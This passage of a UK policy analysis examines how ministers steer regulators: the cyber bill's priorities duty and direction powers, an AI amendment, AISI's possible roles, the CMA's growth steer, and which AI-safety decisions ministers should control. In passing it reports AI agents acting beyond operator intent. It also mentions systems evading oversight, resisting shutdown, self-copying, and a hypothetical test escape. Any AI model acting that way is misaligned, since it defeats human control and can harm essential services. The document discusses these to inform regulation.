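The biggest difference is the duty to "seek to achieve" the objectives. The government suggests that one objective could cover how far regulators' guidance reflects advice from the National Cyber Security Centre. Suppose the centre advised companies to replace a type of old equipment within two years, and the energy regulator Ofgem thought electricity networks needed four. If Ofgem only had to have regard to the objective, it could consider the advice, record why it disagreed and still allow four years in its guidance.

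Under a duty to seek to achieve the objective, Ofgem would have to start by aiming to follow the advice. If a court read those words as the High Court read "seek to further" in the High Weald case, Ofgem would have to recognise that four years conflicted with the objective and justify the difference. It might also have to look for a way to come closer to the objective, such as a two-year deadline for the most exposed equipment. It could still set four years for the rest, but it would need a better reason than preferring its own view after considering the matter.

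The Bill would come close to letting ministers write statutory objectives themselves. Parliament would write the verb in the duty, and ministers would supply the objectives later in a document that MPs and peers could reject but not amend. In the High Weald case, Parliament had written both the verb and the purpose.

Ministers' statement has to be about the security and resilience of network and information systems, so it would be hard to include a growth target. By contrast, every priority in their latest telecoms statement has growth in its title. The duty applies only to a regulator's work under the NIS rules, so Ofcom would have to seek to achieve ministers' objectives when it dealt with a data centre's cyber security, but not when it dealt with a television channel.

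The government's paper describes statements of priorities as common in other areas, "including telecoms and online safety". Ofcom does receive statements in both areas, but it has no duty to seek to achieve what they set out. The change is more striking for the Information Commission, the new name for the data protection regulator. Labour dropped a Conservative plan to send this regulator a statement that it would only have had to consider, but the bill would require it to seek to achieve ministers' objectives in its cyber work. The threat to its independence is smaller in cyber work, which mostly concerns private digital companies and not the government's own use of personal data.

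The three-year rule gives regulators some stability, but ministers could change the statement sooner after a general election or a significant change in the threat or in government policy. The cyber threat changes all the time, so a minister could nearly always point to a significant change, often with good reason. Narayan (2026) reports in *Artificial intelligence update* that, according to AISI's tests since late 2024, it takes only five months for frontier models to progress to cyber tasks twice as long as those they could reliably finish before. If that continued for three years, the tasks would become roughly 150 times longer.

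The reporting arrangements also favour ministers. Ofcom writes its own review of what it has done about the online safety statement, so it can explain a disagreement in its own words. Under the cyber bill, regulators would give information to the minister, who would write the annual report on what they had done and planned to do. A regulator that thought an objective was mistaken would depend on the minister to report this fairly, or have to publish its objection separately.

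The case for the stronger duty is that a hostile state can attack through whichever sector is weakest, so it makes sense to set a common standard. If each of the 12 regulators could consider the standard and then depart from it, the statement might not fix the inconsistency that led ministers to propose it. This argument would not apply to a single frontier AI body, because inconsistency between regulators would not arise.

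### What ministers told the Commons

MPs debated the four clauses in committee on 10 February 2026. TheyWorkForYou's *Clause 25* (2026) records that Alison Griffiths, a Conservative MP, asked Narayan to confirm that the statement was not meant as "indirect instruction". She also asked whether regulators would keep clear discretion where evidence from their own sector supported a different approach.

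Narayan replied that ministers would set objectives within regulators' existing statutory duties, and that regulators would be free to pursue them in the ways they thought most appropriate for their sectors. This only partly answered Griffiths, who had also asked about a regulator whose evidence suggested that the objective was wrong. Under the bill's wording, such a regulator would still have to seek to achieve the objective unless that conflicted with another duty or the regulator had a strong enough justification for not doing so.

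His reference to existing duties offers some protection. If a regulator could meet an objective only by breaching its own Act, it would have to follow the Act. The protection is weaker where the Act leaves the regulator a choice, as most regulators' Acts do on most questions.

Ben Spencer, who spoke for the Conservatives, supported the aim of the clauses and noted that a review under the previous government had found the same inconsistency. He asked what would happen when a regulator failed to meet the objectives. Narayan listed money, information, the statement itself and the departments' usual oversight of their regulators, but did not mention a penalty. A regulator that ignored an objective would face a critical report, questions from its department and perhaps a claim in court.

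Griffiths and Spencer also pressed Narayan on staffing, because regulators already struggle to recruit cyber security specialists. He said that regulators would be able to recover their costs from the companies they regulate, which would pay for more staff. Spencer doubted that the money would lead to more recruits. The shortage also matters for the duty, because a regulator without enough specialists could seek to achieve an objective in good faith and still make little progress.

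Griffiths asked whether the annual reports would be substantial enough for Parliament to judge what regulators were doing. The bill requires ministers to report only "in general terms", and Narayan did not promise more detail, though he expected MPs to question ministers about the reports. The committee approved all four clauses without a vote. By 26 August, peers had tabled no amendments to clause 27, which contains the seek-to-achieve duty. The only amendment to clause 25 would have made ministers consider the National Cyber Security Centre's timetable for moving to encryption that can resist quantum computers.

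### The power to give orders

Part 4 of the bill would let ministers direct regulators, and the companies they regulate, for national security. *Power to direct regulators*, a government policy paper updated in March 2026, explains the power over regulators. Before giving a direction, the minister would have to consider other ways to get the same result and judge that the direction was necessary for national security. The minister would also have to consider effects such as the cost to the economy and judge that the direction was proportionate to the risk.

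A direction would require the regulator to do, or not do, something by a certain date. For example, the minister could make a regulator change its guidance, pass a warning to companies or collect information from them for the government. The power is meant for emergencies, so a long consultation would defeat its purpose. The minister would be "expected to engage" the regulator beforehand, which sounds looser than the 40 days that regulators get to comment on a draft statement.

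In the government's example, a hostile state invades one of Britain's partners, and the National Cyber Security Centre concludes that Britain faces more espionage and disruption. The minister could then direct regulators to update their guidance and advise companies to take precautions.

This use of the power is hard to object to, but it is an easy case. A sensible regulator would probably update its guidance as soon as central government warned it, so a direction would mainly save time. The power matters more when a regulator disagrees, perhaps because it thinks the precautions would interrupt the supply of water or electricity. The government gives no example of such a disagreement, or of directing a regulator to stop doing something.

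Only five regulators could receive a direction:

- the Civil Aviation Authority
- Ofcom
- Ofgem
- the Drinking Water Quality Regulator for Scotland
- the Information Commission

The other regulators sit inside government departments or devolved governments. The policy paper gives no reason for excluding them, but for those inside UK departments the reason is fairly clear. Their officials already act for a minister, as AISI's do, so that minister can instruct them without a new power. In an example from DSIT's *Memorandum from the Department of Science, Innovation and Technology*, Ofgem and the energy department would jointly regulate companies that can remotely control large numbers of household appliances. A minister would need the new power to direct Ofgem, but the energy secretary could instruct the department's officials without it. Devolved governments answer to their own parliaments,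 which is a good reason for a UK minister not to give orders to their staff.

If Parliament made AISI legally separate from its department, AISI would move from the second group to the first, and ministers would have to meet whatever tests Parliament attached to their power to direct it. Ministers don't currently have to show that an instruction to AISI is necessary or proportionate.

The minister would normally have to lay a copy of each direction before Parliament, but could withhold the whole direction if publishing it would be against the interests of national security. The minister could also leave out parts that would damage national security or do unreasonable harm to someone's commercial interests. Some secrecy is necessary, because publishing an order to fix a weakness would show attackers where to look, but the minister who gave the order would also decide whether Parliament saw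 it.

Spencer raised this problem in the debate on clause 43, which covers directions to companies. He asked whether Parliament would have some mechanism to scrutinise directions even when ministers had redacted them, and Narayan answered "Yes". Spencer returned to the matter in a point of order two weeks later, after members had received a letter (Parallel Parliament, 2026).

The government's policy paper, updated ten days later, describes no way for MPs or peers to see a direction to a regulator that the minister has withheld. The Intelligence and Security Committee would be an obvious choice to see such directions, since it already sees secret material. If Parliament gave ministers a similar power over an AI body, it could name that committee in the Act rather than rely on a minister's assurance.

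Companies would face penalties if they disobeyed a direction under clause 43. The government proposed changes to Part 4 in the Lords, including a new clause on "vendor-related directions". In the August list of amendments, Baroness Lloyd proposed removing the words "on the Secretary of State" from the bill's description of who would receive Part 4's powers. Other ministers or bodies may therefore be able to use some of them.

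### The AI amendment of October 2026

When ministers introduced the bill, it was unclear whether it covered AI models. In August, Baroness Kidron and Lord Clement-Jones tabled an amendment to find out whether the bill's definition of a digital service included generative AI. By then, ministers were under pressure to act. In his September statement to Parliament, Narayan described several incidents over the summer in which AI agents had taken serious actions their operators did not intend. OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI had all reported such incidents.

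On 4 September, Howse (2026) reported in *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill* that ministers were exploring powers to restrict access to AI systems that posed serious national security risks. On 12 October, ministers said in the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) that they would look at strengthening the bill to protect hospitals, utilities and other essential services against AI, including systems that evade human oversight. They also wanted a way to identify and report near misses. They tabled an amendment a week later.

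Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* presents the amendment as a way for the government to understand how AI cyber security incidents happen and stop them from happening again, with the details to follow in secondary legislation after consultation with industry. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, describes broader powers that would give the government very wide discretion to inspect AI companies, test their systems and require developers to test their own models. Companies that refused could face sanctions.

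Both accounts could be accurate. A government that wants to know why an AI agent attacked a hospital's computers needs to examine the agent, and the developer may be the only one who can provide it. Secondary legislation may largely determine whether ministers could demand a model only after an incident or also before its release, which is the distinction that matters for developers.

Smith explains that the powers would reach developers through their customers. If an energy company or data centre used an AI model, the model's developer could come within the bill as a critical supplier. Under the bill as DSIT described it in 2025, a regulator can designate a supplier as critical if three conditions hold:

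- It supplies goods or services to a provider of essential or digital services.
- It relies on network and information systems to do so.
- An incident affecting those systems could disrupt the services badly enough to have a significant impact on the economy or on daily life.

A company that runs a model for an electricity network from its own data centre could meet all three. Using the same model to write marketing emails would not make its developer a critical supplier. Smith thinks developers of open-weight models could also be covered, but this seems doubtful under the 2025 definition because an energy company that has downloaded a model can run it without using the developer's systems. The October amendment may have been meant to fill this gap.

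This route would also leave out some of the most dangerous cases. A new model that nobody in an essential service has adopted could still help someone design a biological weapon. If the government's powers depended on who was using a model, they would be weakest just before a release, when AISI's testing is most useful.

DSIT explained that, even before October, the bill let ministers make regulations covering suppliers "whether or not established in the UK" and give regulators powers to inspect companies, carry out tests and interview people. The regulations could set fines of up to £17 million or 10% of annual turnover, whichever was higher, with a right of appeal. A British law over foreign AI companies would be new, as Smith says, but the amendment built on powers that MPs had already debated.

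### Was there enough scrutiny?

Smith objected mainly to the timing. Ministers tabled the clause at the last stage at which the Lords could make substantial changes, and she expected the debate on Monday 26 October to be the only real chance to examine it in either House. She asked where the democratic scrutiny was for Britain's first powers over such an important technology.

The Commons has to agree to anything the Lords add to a bill, and MPs considered the Lords' amendments on 24 November. But debates at that stage are short and cover many amendments together. MPs had spent much of February going through the original bill clause by clause, and an AI clause that arrived in October could not get the same scrutiny.

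The government replies that scrutiny will come later. On 12 October the Cabinet Office promised to work out the details with parliamentarians, technical experts and the operators who would have to carry out the measures. Consulting experts could well improve the rules, but it does not replace a parliamentary debate on whether the government should have the powers. Parliament can't amend secondary legislation. Some regulations under the original bill would need a vote in both Houses, while others would take effect unless one House objected.

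There is a serious argument for leaving details to regulations. Ministers have had no general power to update the NIS rules since Britain repealed the law that gave effect to its EU membership, and DSIT says this has left the country exposed. In 2024 an attack on an NHS supplier led hospitals to postpone more than 11,000 appointments and procedures, and an attack on a Ministry of Defence payroll contractor exposed the records of 27,000 current and former military personnel. AI is changing faster than either kind of threat did, so rules that only a new Act could change would soon be out of date. That is a good reason to let ministers update technical requirements, but a weaker reason to leave Parliament unsure who may demand a model and when.

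Smith also worries that regulation will make companies slower to release models in Britain, which has no leading general-purpose developer of its own. She cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that companies had delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK compared with the US, and 11% in the EU. These figures are a reasonable warning, but they don't show how much delay a power to test models would add. Britain had no law on frontier AI when companies made those decisions, so the British delays must have had other causes, such as data protection law or commercial choices.

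Other critics think the bill does too little. The Lords National Resilience Committee concluded in November that the bill fell short of the security standards the country needed (Martin, 2026, *British government ‘complacent’ on cyber threats from hostile states, peers warn*). The committee wanted ministers to regulate more organisations and give regulators enough resources to enforce the rules.

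### Does the bill give AISI a role?

AISI is not one of the 12 NIS regulators, and ministers did not introduce the bill to put AISI on a statutory footing. Several peers proposed amendments to give it a role, and the table sets out those from the August list.

| Who proposed it | What AISI would do |
|---|---|
| Baroness Kidron | Decide, as the Information Commission also could, that a small digital company poses enough risk to come under the rules |
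| Lord Tarassenko | Issue guidance that digital companies relying on AI would have to follow |
| Baroness Harding | Ask a digital company for a further report after an incident |
| Baroness Kidron, Lord Clement-Jones and Baroness Harding | Assess and approve certain AI products before anyone can offer them in the UK |
| Baroness Kidron | Advise ministers on how to measure Britain's dependence on foreign technology |

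The peers tabled these amendments for Grand Committee, where a single objection defeats one, so they were mainly a way to draw out the government's position.

The most ambitious proposal would require approval before release. Developers would have to show that a product could not cross certain "red lines", such as evading shutdown, copying itself in ways that put data at risk or helping a hostile state build weapons to attack infrastructure. AISI would become a licensing body, although its founding paper ruled out declaring any system safe. It would also have to certify that a model lacked a capability, which is much harder than showing that it had one.

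None of the five amendments would give AISI a statutory objective or make it independent of ministers. While AISI remains part of a department, a law that requires its approval in effect requires a minister's approval. If a minister wanted a product on the market, the civil service code would protect the findings of AISI's scientists, but no Act would stop the minister from overruling their decision.

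AISI's role in the government's own amendment is less clear. Smith describes powers that belong to the government. Ministers would probably ask AISI's staff to do the work, because AISI has the most experience in government of testing frontier models, but the staff would be using the government's legal power rather than a power of AISI's own. A month after ministers tabled the amendment, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee still counted the lack of powers to obtain models as a gap in British law.

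The original bill would also give ministers two ways to bring AISI in later. Clause 24 would let them make regulations designating a new regulator, provided it carries out public functions and both Houses approve. Clause 33 would let them give particular tasks, such as issuing guidance, to a public body that is not a regulator. Both clauses refer to a "person", and AISI has no separate legal identity, so for now the regulations would probably have to name a minister instead.

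If a later Act made AISI a separate body, ministers could designate it directly as a regulator. AISI would then have to seek to achieve the objectives in the cyber statement as well as any in its own Act, and ministers might also be able to direct it for national security. Ministers could therefore regain, through the cyber rules, some of the control over AISI that Parliament had limited in an AI Act. To prevent this, the AI Act would need to specify whether AISI's duties under that Act or under the cyber rules come first when they conflict.

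## How do ministers steer a regulator without giving it orders?

Ministers can change a regulator's priorities without a statutory power to do so. The clearest recent case is the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which reviews mergers and enforces competition and consumer law. The CMA makes its decisions independently and, according to the House of Lords Industry and Regulators Committee's *Time is money* (2026), is one of the few leading regulators with no formal growth duty. Yet between October 2024 and May 2025 ministers made growth its main theme through a speech, a letter, the appointment of a new chair and a published strategic steer.

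### Seven months at the CMA

In October 2024 Keir Starmer, then prime minister, told an investment summit that he would make every regulator take growth seriously, "especially our economic and competition regulators" (Social Market Foundation, *Growth and consumers*, 2024). The next month Sarah Cardell, the CMA's chief executive, promised in a speech to change how the CMA worked, starting with mergers.

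On 24 December 2024 Starmer, his chancellor and his business secretary wrote to 17 regulators. The aviation regulator's copy, 10 Downing Street's *A new approach to ensure regulators and regulations support growth* (2024), asked it for five measurable commitments that it could carry out within a year and "within a tolerable level of risk", but ministers did not specify that level. The regulator had until 16 January to reply.

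Cardell and the CMA's chair, Marcus Bokkerink, replied on 13 January. Their *Response to correspondence from government* (Bokkerink and Cardell, 2025) offered five actions, including tackling illegal bid-rigging in public contracts and advising on industrial strategy. Ministers had asked for new ideas, but these were mostly existing ones, all taken from a draft annual plan that the CMA published that day.

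Eight days later the government announced that Doug Gurr, a former head of Amazon's British business, would replace Bokkerink as interim chair. UK Parliament's *The Competition and Markets Authority* (2025) gives the official account, that Bokkerink resigned and the business secretary accepted his resignation. Civil Service World's *Ministers oust CMA chair* reported it as a removal. Rachel Reeves, the chancellor, came close to confirming this at Davos, where she said Bokkerink had a "different strategic approach" and had recognised that he should make way for someone who shared the government's mission (Alliance News' *UK CMA boss stepped down over "different approach", says chancellor* (2025)). Because he resigned, ministers did not have to show a legal ground for dismissing him. Retail Week quoted his warning that competition authorities should not become "vulnerable to short-term expediency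 or vested interests".

On 13 February ministers published a draft steer for consultation. Earlier that day Cardell had announced a package of changes to merger reviews. The final steer followed on 15 May.

### What the steer can require

Governments have issued steers to the CMA since 2014, normally one in each Parliament. Greenberg Traurig's *UK Government's 2025 Strategic Priorities for the CMA* describes them as non-binding statements that ministers expect the CMA to have regard to. No Act creates that expectation, so the steer is weaker in law than the statement of strategic priorities that Ofcom receives. Parliament does not vote on the steer, and ministers can replace it at any time. Freshfields' *The UK Government's Strategic Steer to the CMA* explains that ministers also stay out of individual cases by settled practice.

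In the UK government's *Strategic steer to the Competition and Markets Authority* (2025), ministers confined themselves to matters on which the CMA has discretion. When it chooses what to investigate or how to remedy a problem, it should consider:

- giving priority to action that helps growth and investment
- concentrating on markets and harms that particularly affect people and businesses in the UK
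- supporting the eight sectors in the government's industrial strategy.

The CMA should also avoid duplicating foreign authorities' work on the same market, and report each year on how it has applied the steer. Ministers, in turn, promised to answer the CMA's recommendations about markets within 90 days, and to accept them unless there were compelling reasons not to.

Regulators have discretion over much of their work. Suppose the CMA has staff for only one new market study and must choose between care home fees and the supply of data centre equipment. It could lawfully choose care homes, but the steer clearly favours data centres, and the CMA would have to account for its choice in its annual report. The steer is less helpful when aims conflict. Ministers did not explain what the CMA should do about a merger that would bring investment but raise prices.

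### How much did the steer change?

Most of the CMA's changes came before the final steer, as the dates show.

| Change | When the CMA announced it | What ministers had done by then |
|---|---|---|
| Programme to improve how it works, including a new process for in-depth merger reviews | Began in early 2023 | Labour was not yet in office |
| Promise of faster and more predictable merger reviews | November 2024 | Starmer's speech |
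| Review of merger remedies, and a plan to report on its contribution to growth | By 13 January 2025 | The December letter as well |
| Shorter merger timetables, clearer limits on which deals it reviews, and possibly leaving more global deals to other authorities | 13 February 2025 | A new chair, and a draft steer due that day |
| Reporting on the steer itself, and publishing feedback from businesses and consumers | After May 2025 | The final steer |

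*New CMA proposals to drive growth, investment and business confidence* (Cardell, 2025) set a target of 40 working days for the discussions before a formal merger review, which then took 65 on average. For straightforward cases, the target for the first formal stage would fall from 35 working days to 25. Cardell traced the package to her November speech, which makes it hard to credit ministers' steer for the changes. But the CMA had been expecting a steer since at least January and was talking to officials about it, so ministers' wishes could have influenced the package before they published anything.

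The new reporting requirements are the only changes that clearly came from the steer. Wider pressure from ministers probably had more effect than it did, and everyone at the CMA would have seen from Bokkerink's departure how serious ministers were. But nobody can tell how much of the February package Cardell would have announced if Bokkerink had stayed.

The government has given two accounts of what prompted the CMA's recent steps. Its summary of *Refining our competition regime*, a January 2026 consultation, describes them as a response to the May steer. The consultation document more carefully describes them as a response to the government's general call for regulators to support growth, which fits the dates better.

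The steer has not stopped the CMA from acting against large companies. *Direct consumer enforcement* (Cochrane, 2026) reports that the CMA opened six consumer investigations between April and October 2026, including into Ryanair and Microsoft, and imposed fines of more than £11.8 million. In October it also proposed giving Microsoft's business software "strategic market status", which would let the CMA set rules for the company's conduct (CMA, *Proposed decision*, 2026). This is only modest evidence of independence, because ministers had asked the CMA to use its new consumer and digital powers. MPs on the Commons business committee still had concerns about the CMA's approach to enforcement when they considered Gurr's appointment as permanent chair, which the government confirmed in February 2026 (Macfarlanes, *Confirmation of CMA permanent Chair highlights the political tightrope*).

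### Changing who decides

Ministers now want to change the CMA by statute. Independent panels currently decide in-depth merger cases and market investigations, and the law keeps the CMA's senior leaders out of those decisions. Linklaters' *Government proposes amends to UK competition regime* explains that sub-committees of the CMA's board would take over. The business secretary would also gain a formal role in more of the CMA's guidance, according to Paul, Weiss' *UK Government Consults on Sweeping Reforms to the Mergers and Markets Regimes*. The King's Speech in May 2026 included a Competition Reform Bill to replace the panels (Norton Rose Fulbright's *Pushing ahead*).

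There is a fair argument for this, because the CMA's leaders answer to Parliament for its performance yet cannot take part in its most important decisions or make them consistent. But ministers choose the chair, and the panels limit how much that choice can affect any particular merger. Weil's *UK government sets out CMA reform agenda* asks whether the reforms would open the door to political interference. The steer would still exclude individual cases, but the people deciding those cases would include board members who had promised ministers to support growth.

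### The Treasury's letters to the financial regulators

Ministers steer the financial regulators more formally. At least once in each Parliament, the Treasury must send the FCA and the PRA recommendations about the government's economic policy, publish them and lay them before Parliament. The regulators must have regard to these recommendations when they consider how to advance their objectives.

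The Financial Services and Markets Act 2023, which gave both regulators their growth objective, also requires them to respond to the Treasury's recommendations, a duty the law firm Pinsent Masons noted when ministers introduced the bill. Within a year, each regulator must tell the Treasury what it has done or intends to do about the recommendations, or why it is doing nothing. A regulator can therefore lawfully refuse a recommendation if it gives reasons.

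Reeves sent recommendations on growth in November 2024, about six weeks before the letter to the 17 regulators. The FCA welcomed both together in its January reply, *A new approach to ensure regulators and regulations support growth* (2025), although only the recommendations had legal force. In return, it asked ministers to accept that it would "take greater risks", and called their acceptance crucial. If looser rules later hurt some consumers, the FCA could point to this reply.

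The December 2024 letter got results faster than the statute demands. Although no Act required him to, Woods (2025) replied for the PRA within about three weeks and wrote again in December 2025 to report on the five changes he had offered.

### Money, targets and letters to other ministers

Ministers can set a body's priorities through its budget. AISI's extra £120 million came with stated uses, so its scientists would have to find other money to study anything else. The FCA is less exposed to this pressure because it charges the firms it regulates, whereas the CMA gets most of its money from the Treasury.

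Public targets also influence regulators. Ministers aim to cut the administrative cost of regulation by a quarter, or £5.6 billion a year. The House of Lords Industry and Regulators Committee worried that this would focus attention on paperwork, which costs businesses less than complying with the rules. The target covers all regulation, and the Gambling Commission, which ministers had not included among the 17 key regulators, told the committee that it was discussing the target with its department.

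In July 2026 ministers set out how departments should use these methods together. The UK government's *Regulator Sponsorship Charter* (2026) tells departments to issue steers, agree "growth goals", hold ministerial performance reviews twice a year and use appointments to find leaders who will "embed a pro-growth culture". It also tells them to respect regulators' legal independence and to give regulators a way to report conflicts between their aims. A regulator could use such reports to make ministers say which aim they prefer. But the instruction about appointments also gives a chair who wants a second term a reason to favour growth.

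HM Treasury's *The Simplification and Agency of Government* (2026), a September letter to all ministers, tells them to consult formally only where a statute requires it, where fairness demands it or where they see a good case. It also allows them to take decisions with a high legal risk if they have a tenable legal argument. The letter contains no instructions for any particular regulator, but it asks for the same approach to consultation across the wider public sector.

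### Does informal pressure make legal protection pointless?

The CMA's experience gives this claim some support. Ministers replaced its chair despite its independence, and it changed several policies without being ordered to. None of this required a vote in Parliament.

But the law limited what ministers could get. Cardell promised to clarify which mergers the CMA would review, but only "as far as legally possible", because Parliament had set the tests. The panels kept the power to decide in-depth cases, whatever the new chair thought. Ministers need a Competition Reform Bill to change that, because pressure alone could not. Statute protected the decisions that Parliament had defined and given to a specific decision-maker, but it did much less to protect choices about priorities, speed and style.

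This is a problem for a frontier AI body that only tests and advises, because much of its work consists of such choices. A safety objective would stop a minister from changing the body's purpose by announcement, as Kyle did when he renamed AISI, but it would do little to stop a director from guessing what the minister wanted and quietly testing less.

### Is a published steer better than private pressure?

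A published steer like the CMA's is easier to scrutinise because anyone can read it, compare it with the annual report and object if ministers ask for something improper. By contrast, the December letter first became public through a Sky News report, according to BBC's *Starmer asks UK regulators for ideas to boost growth*, and regulators' replies came out through the prime minister's correspondence with the Commons Liaison Committee (UKRN). What ministers said to Bokkerink before he resigned is still not public.

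Published steers can still be unclear. In its March 2025 *Action Plan regulators and regulation support growth*, the UK government admitted that earlier steers had been inexact and had often left regulators less sure which duties came first. Dan Corry, who reviewed environmental regulation for the government, told the Lords committee that politicians prefer to leave difficult trade-offs to regulators, which he called "a recipe for confusion and chaos". He wanted steers to address those trade-offs. Ofsted warned the same committee that too many steers, or overly prescriptive ones, could erode regulators' independence.

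A published steer can also be harder for a regulator's chief executive to ignore than a minister's private complaint, because companies can quote it back to her in meetings.

On balance, a published steer is still better than private pressure, because Parliament can challenge a request it can see. But it helps only if it replaces that pressure, and at the CMA it did not. The CMA's chair left three weeks before the government published a draft, so people who responded to the consultation were commenting on a policy that ministers had already begun to enforce.

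The procedure for issuing a steer also needs to be in an Act if it is to last. Under the September letter, ministers should by default decide and proceed without formal consultation. A minister who followed it could issue the next CMA steer without a draft, but would still have to consult on Ofcom's statement because the Online Safety Act requires it. That requirement may not last either, because the government plans to repeal thousands of statutory duties to consult and report, and to keep such duties only by exception.

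## Which decisions should ministers be able to make for the body?

Ministers could replace the CMA's chair and change its priorities, but they could not decide a merger, because Parliament had given that decision to someone else. An AI Act could protect a frontier AI body in the same way by naming the decisions that belong to it. A general promise of independence would not be enough, since a body can control how it runs its tests and still have no say over what it tests or what happens to the results.

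Five decisions matter most: how much risk is acceptable, which risks to study first, how to test, what to conclude from a test and whether to publish the findings, and whether to stop a model. Ministers have a good claim to make some of these decisions but hardly any to make others.

### How much risk is acceptable

Ministers should decide how much danger from AI the public should accept in return for new medicines or cheaper software. Scientists can try to estimate how much a model would help someone to make a weapon, but they have no special knowledge of whether the benefits justify the risk, particularly as the risk may fall on people who don't profit. This is a political choice, and voters can remove a government that makes it badly. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee also thinks the government should make this choice.

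Britain is having this argument about nuclear power. ONR's guidance includes a target for the radiation that people outside a nuclear site receive from it, 0.02 millisieverts a year, below which inspectors need not push for more safety measures. The UK government's *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025*, by an independent taskforce under the economist John Fingleton, explains how ONR got the figure:

- ONR treats a yearly risk of death of one in a million, or 0.0001%, as "broadly acceptable" for a member of the public.
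- Each millisievert raises a person's risk of dying from cancer by about 0.005%.
- Dividing 0.0001% by 0.005% gives 0.02 millisieverts.

The average person in Britain receives about 2.7 millisieverts a year, nearly all of it from natural sources and medical procedures.

The 0.005% figure is a scientific estimate, and a minister who changed it to help the industry would be tampering with evidence. The one-in-a-million figure is a judgement about how much risk people should accept. Fingleton's taskforce thought that the government should make that judgement and that regulators had made it only because ministers had not. Regulators' standards can also drift. In 2006 the nuclear regulator lowered its dose targets because doses in the industry had fallen, although estimates of the risk had hardly changed.

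The argument for independence is mostly about pressure on ministers. A minister who is seeking a large investment from an AI company has a reason to accept slightly more risk, and developers could not plan for a risk limit that changed with every reshuffle. These objections are strong if the minister sets the limit after seeing a model's results, but much weaker if the minister publishes it beforehand and applies it to every model. Monetary policy already works this way. The Treasury defines price stability for the Bank of England, currently as 2% inflation, and the Bank's committee sets interest rates to achieve it. *Models of Central Banking* (Allen, 2022) describes this as a model in which the government appoints the central bank's leaders but they pursue price stability independently.

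The comparison is weaker for AI. The 0.005% figure converts a dose of radiation into a chance of death, but there is no agreed figure for converting a model's score on a biology test into a chance of an attack. Burnham's principle that humans must always keep control of AI, set out by the Prime Minister's Office, is a decision about acceptable risk. But a tester could not use it to decide whether a model that ignored an order to shut down once in 1,000 trials had passed. The body would have to work out much of the detail itself, as ONR did. If it published its thresholds, ministers could at least change them openly.

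### Which risks to study first

Ministers see secret intelligence that most scientists do not. The business committee's report cites Sir Ken McCallum, the head of MI5, on rogue actors' interest in using AI for biological weapons. If MI5 learned that a group was asking a particular model for help, the government would rightly want someone to test that model the same week. Narayan (2026) told Parliament in *Artificial Intelligence* that AISI works with the national security community, so AISI could probably act on such a tip. Ministers also fund the body, and may have promised an ally a joint test.

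But the body cannot report a danger it never looks for. A minister entering trade talks with the US could postpone a study of an American model until the talks were over, and so would not need to suppress an awkward finding. Some research also takes years, and a team studying how people might lose control of AI systems would achieve little if each new minister gave it a different subject.

Letting ministers add a study but not cancel one could give both them and the body most of what they need. The *Energy Act 2013 Explanatory Notes* give the example of a minister directing the Office for Nuclear Regulation to review nuclear site licence conditions. A financial services provision published by Better Regulation gives the Treasury a more limited power of this kind. After consulting the Bank of England, the Treasury can make it review rules that have been in force for at least a year, if a review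 is in the public interest and the Bank has no adequate plans for one.

Studies requested by ministers can still displace other research. AISI has little more than 100 technical staff, so a minister who ordered ten urgent studies could end its research on a subject without mentioning that subject. An Act could reduce this risk by making ministers pay for the studies they request. Ministers could also influence the programme by sending someone to the meeting that sets it. The Bank of England explained, when the Bank of England Act 1998 was new, that a Treasury observer may speak but not vote at meetings of its Monetary Policy Committee.

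Some public bodies get nearly all their tasks from ministers. For example, ministers issue directions to make the Nuclear Decommissioning Authority responsible for cleaning up a site, as in the UK government's *Directions for Hunterston B* (2026). This is sensible for a body that carries out a government programme, but it would be a poor model for one whose job includes telling the government that something is dangerous.

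### How to test

Ministers have least to contribute on testing methods, and their choices there could do a lot of damage. For example, a minister who could set the number of attempts a model gets at a task would come close to deciding the test's result. If a model succeeds at a hacking task in 1% of attempts, testers have about a 10% chance of seeing it succeed when they let it try ten times, and over a 99% chance when they let it try 500 times.

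Methods also need to stay consistent so that results can be compared. AISI's measurements of how quickly models' cyber skills are growing would be of little use if a new minister had changed the tests halfway through. Developers have more reason to accept an unwelcome result if they know their competitors faced the same test.

Ministers have a legitimate interest in whether the body's tests are safe. According to Narayan, operators in the incidents of summer 2026 had left AI agents to work for hours or days with little human involvement, and AISI itself reported one of them. If an agent escaped from a British government test and attacked a company abroad, ministers would have to answer for it to another government. Ministers could reasonably set general rules on containing dangerous agents and protecting secret material. Such rules would restrict some tests, so the body should be able to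 say publicly if they stopped it from investigating a serious risk.

### What a test found, and whether to publish it

Ministers should not be able to decide what a test found. They can disagree with the finding or pay someone else to repeat the test. But the civil service code already forbids officials to misreport a result, and a new Act should give at least as much protection.

Fingleton's taskforce wanted nuclear regulators to move faster and accused them of excessive caution, but it still considered it essential that nobody outside ONR should intervene in its decisions on how safe the industry is. The taskforce thought that industry, the public and foreign partners would otherwise lose confidence in the regulator. ONR (2025) had similarly argued to the taskforce that its independent assessments complemented the government's nuclear programme, though ONR had an interest in defending itself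 that the taskforce did not share.

Whether ministers should decide what the body publishes is a harder question. A report could teach criminals how to get past a model's safeguards or reveal what the intelligence agencies know, and ministers are better placed than scientists to judge the second danger. They might also want a few days to warn an ally or protect a hospital's computers. Developers have reasons to want time too. A ministerial answer in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* credits AISI's findings with "tangible changes" to models before release, and companies may be less willing to hand over an unfinished model if every weakness in it becomes public immediately.

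All of these are reasons to delay publication or leave out details, but they don't justify letting a minister suppress the conclusion. The US Atomic Energy Commission's handling of its cooling tests showed how easily a government's wish to protect a programme can lead to secrecy. People also have less reason to believe reassuring results if they know that ministers choose which results to release. AISI's report of its own incident is more credible because it was embarrassing.

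The body should decide whether to publish. Ministers could have the power to withhold particular details for national security, provided the published version showed that details had been withheld.

### Whether to stop a model

Nobody in government has a general power to halt the release of a frontier model. If Parliament creates one, ministers will have a strong claim to it. Stopping a widely used model could disrupt hospitals and businesses that depend on it and start a dispute with the US, where the leading developers are based. The foreign secretary and the chancellor would have to deal with the consequences, and to do so well they would need to know about the decision before it became public.

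The case against letting ministers decide whether a model can be released is that developers would lobby them. A minister who had just announced a company's new British data centre would be under great pressure to allow the release of its model, and might then treat a smaller competitor with the same test results more harshly. British law normally keeps politicians out of such decisions. A health and safety inspector, for example, can stop work on a dangerous machine without asking a minister. But the machine is usually in one workplace, while a frontier model may have millions of users, so the precedent only partly applies.

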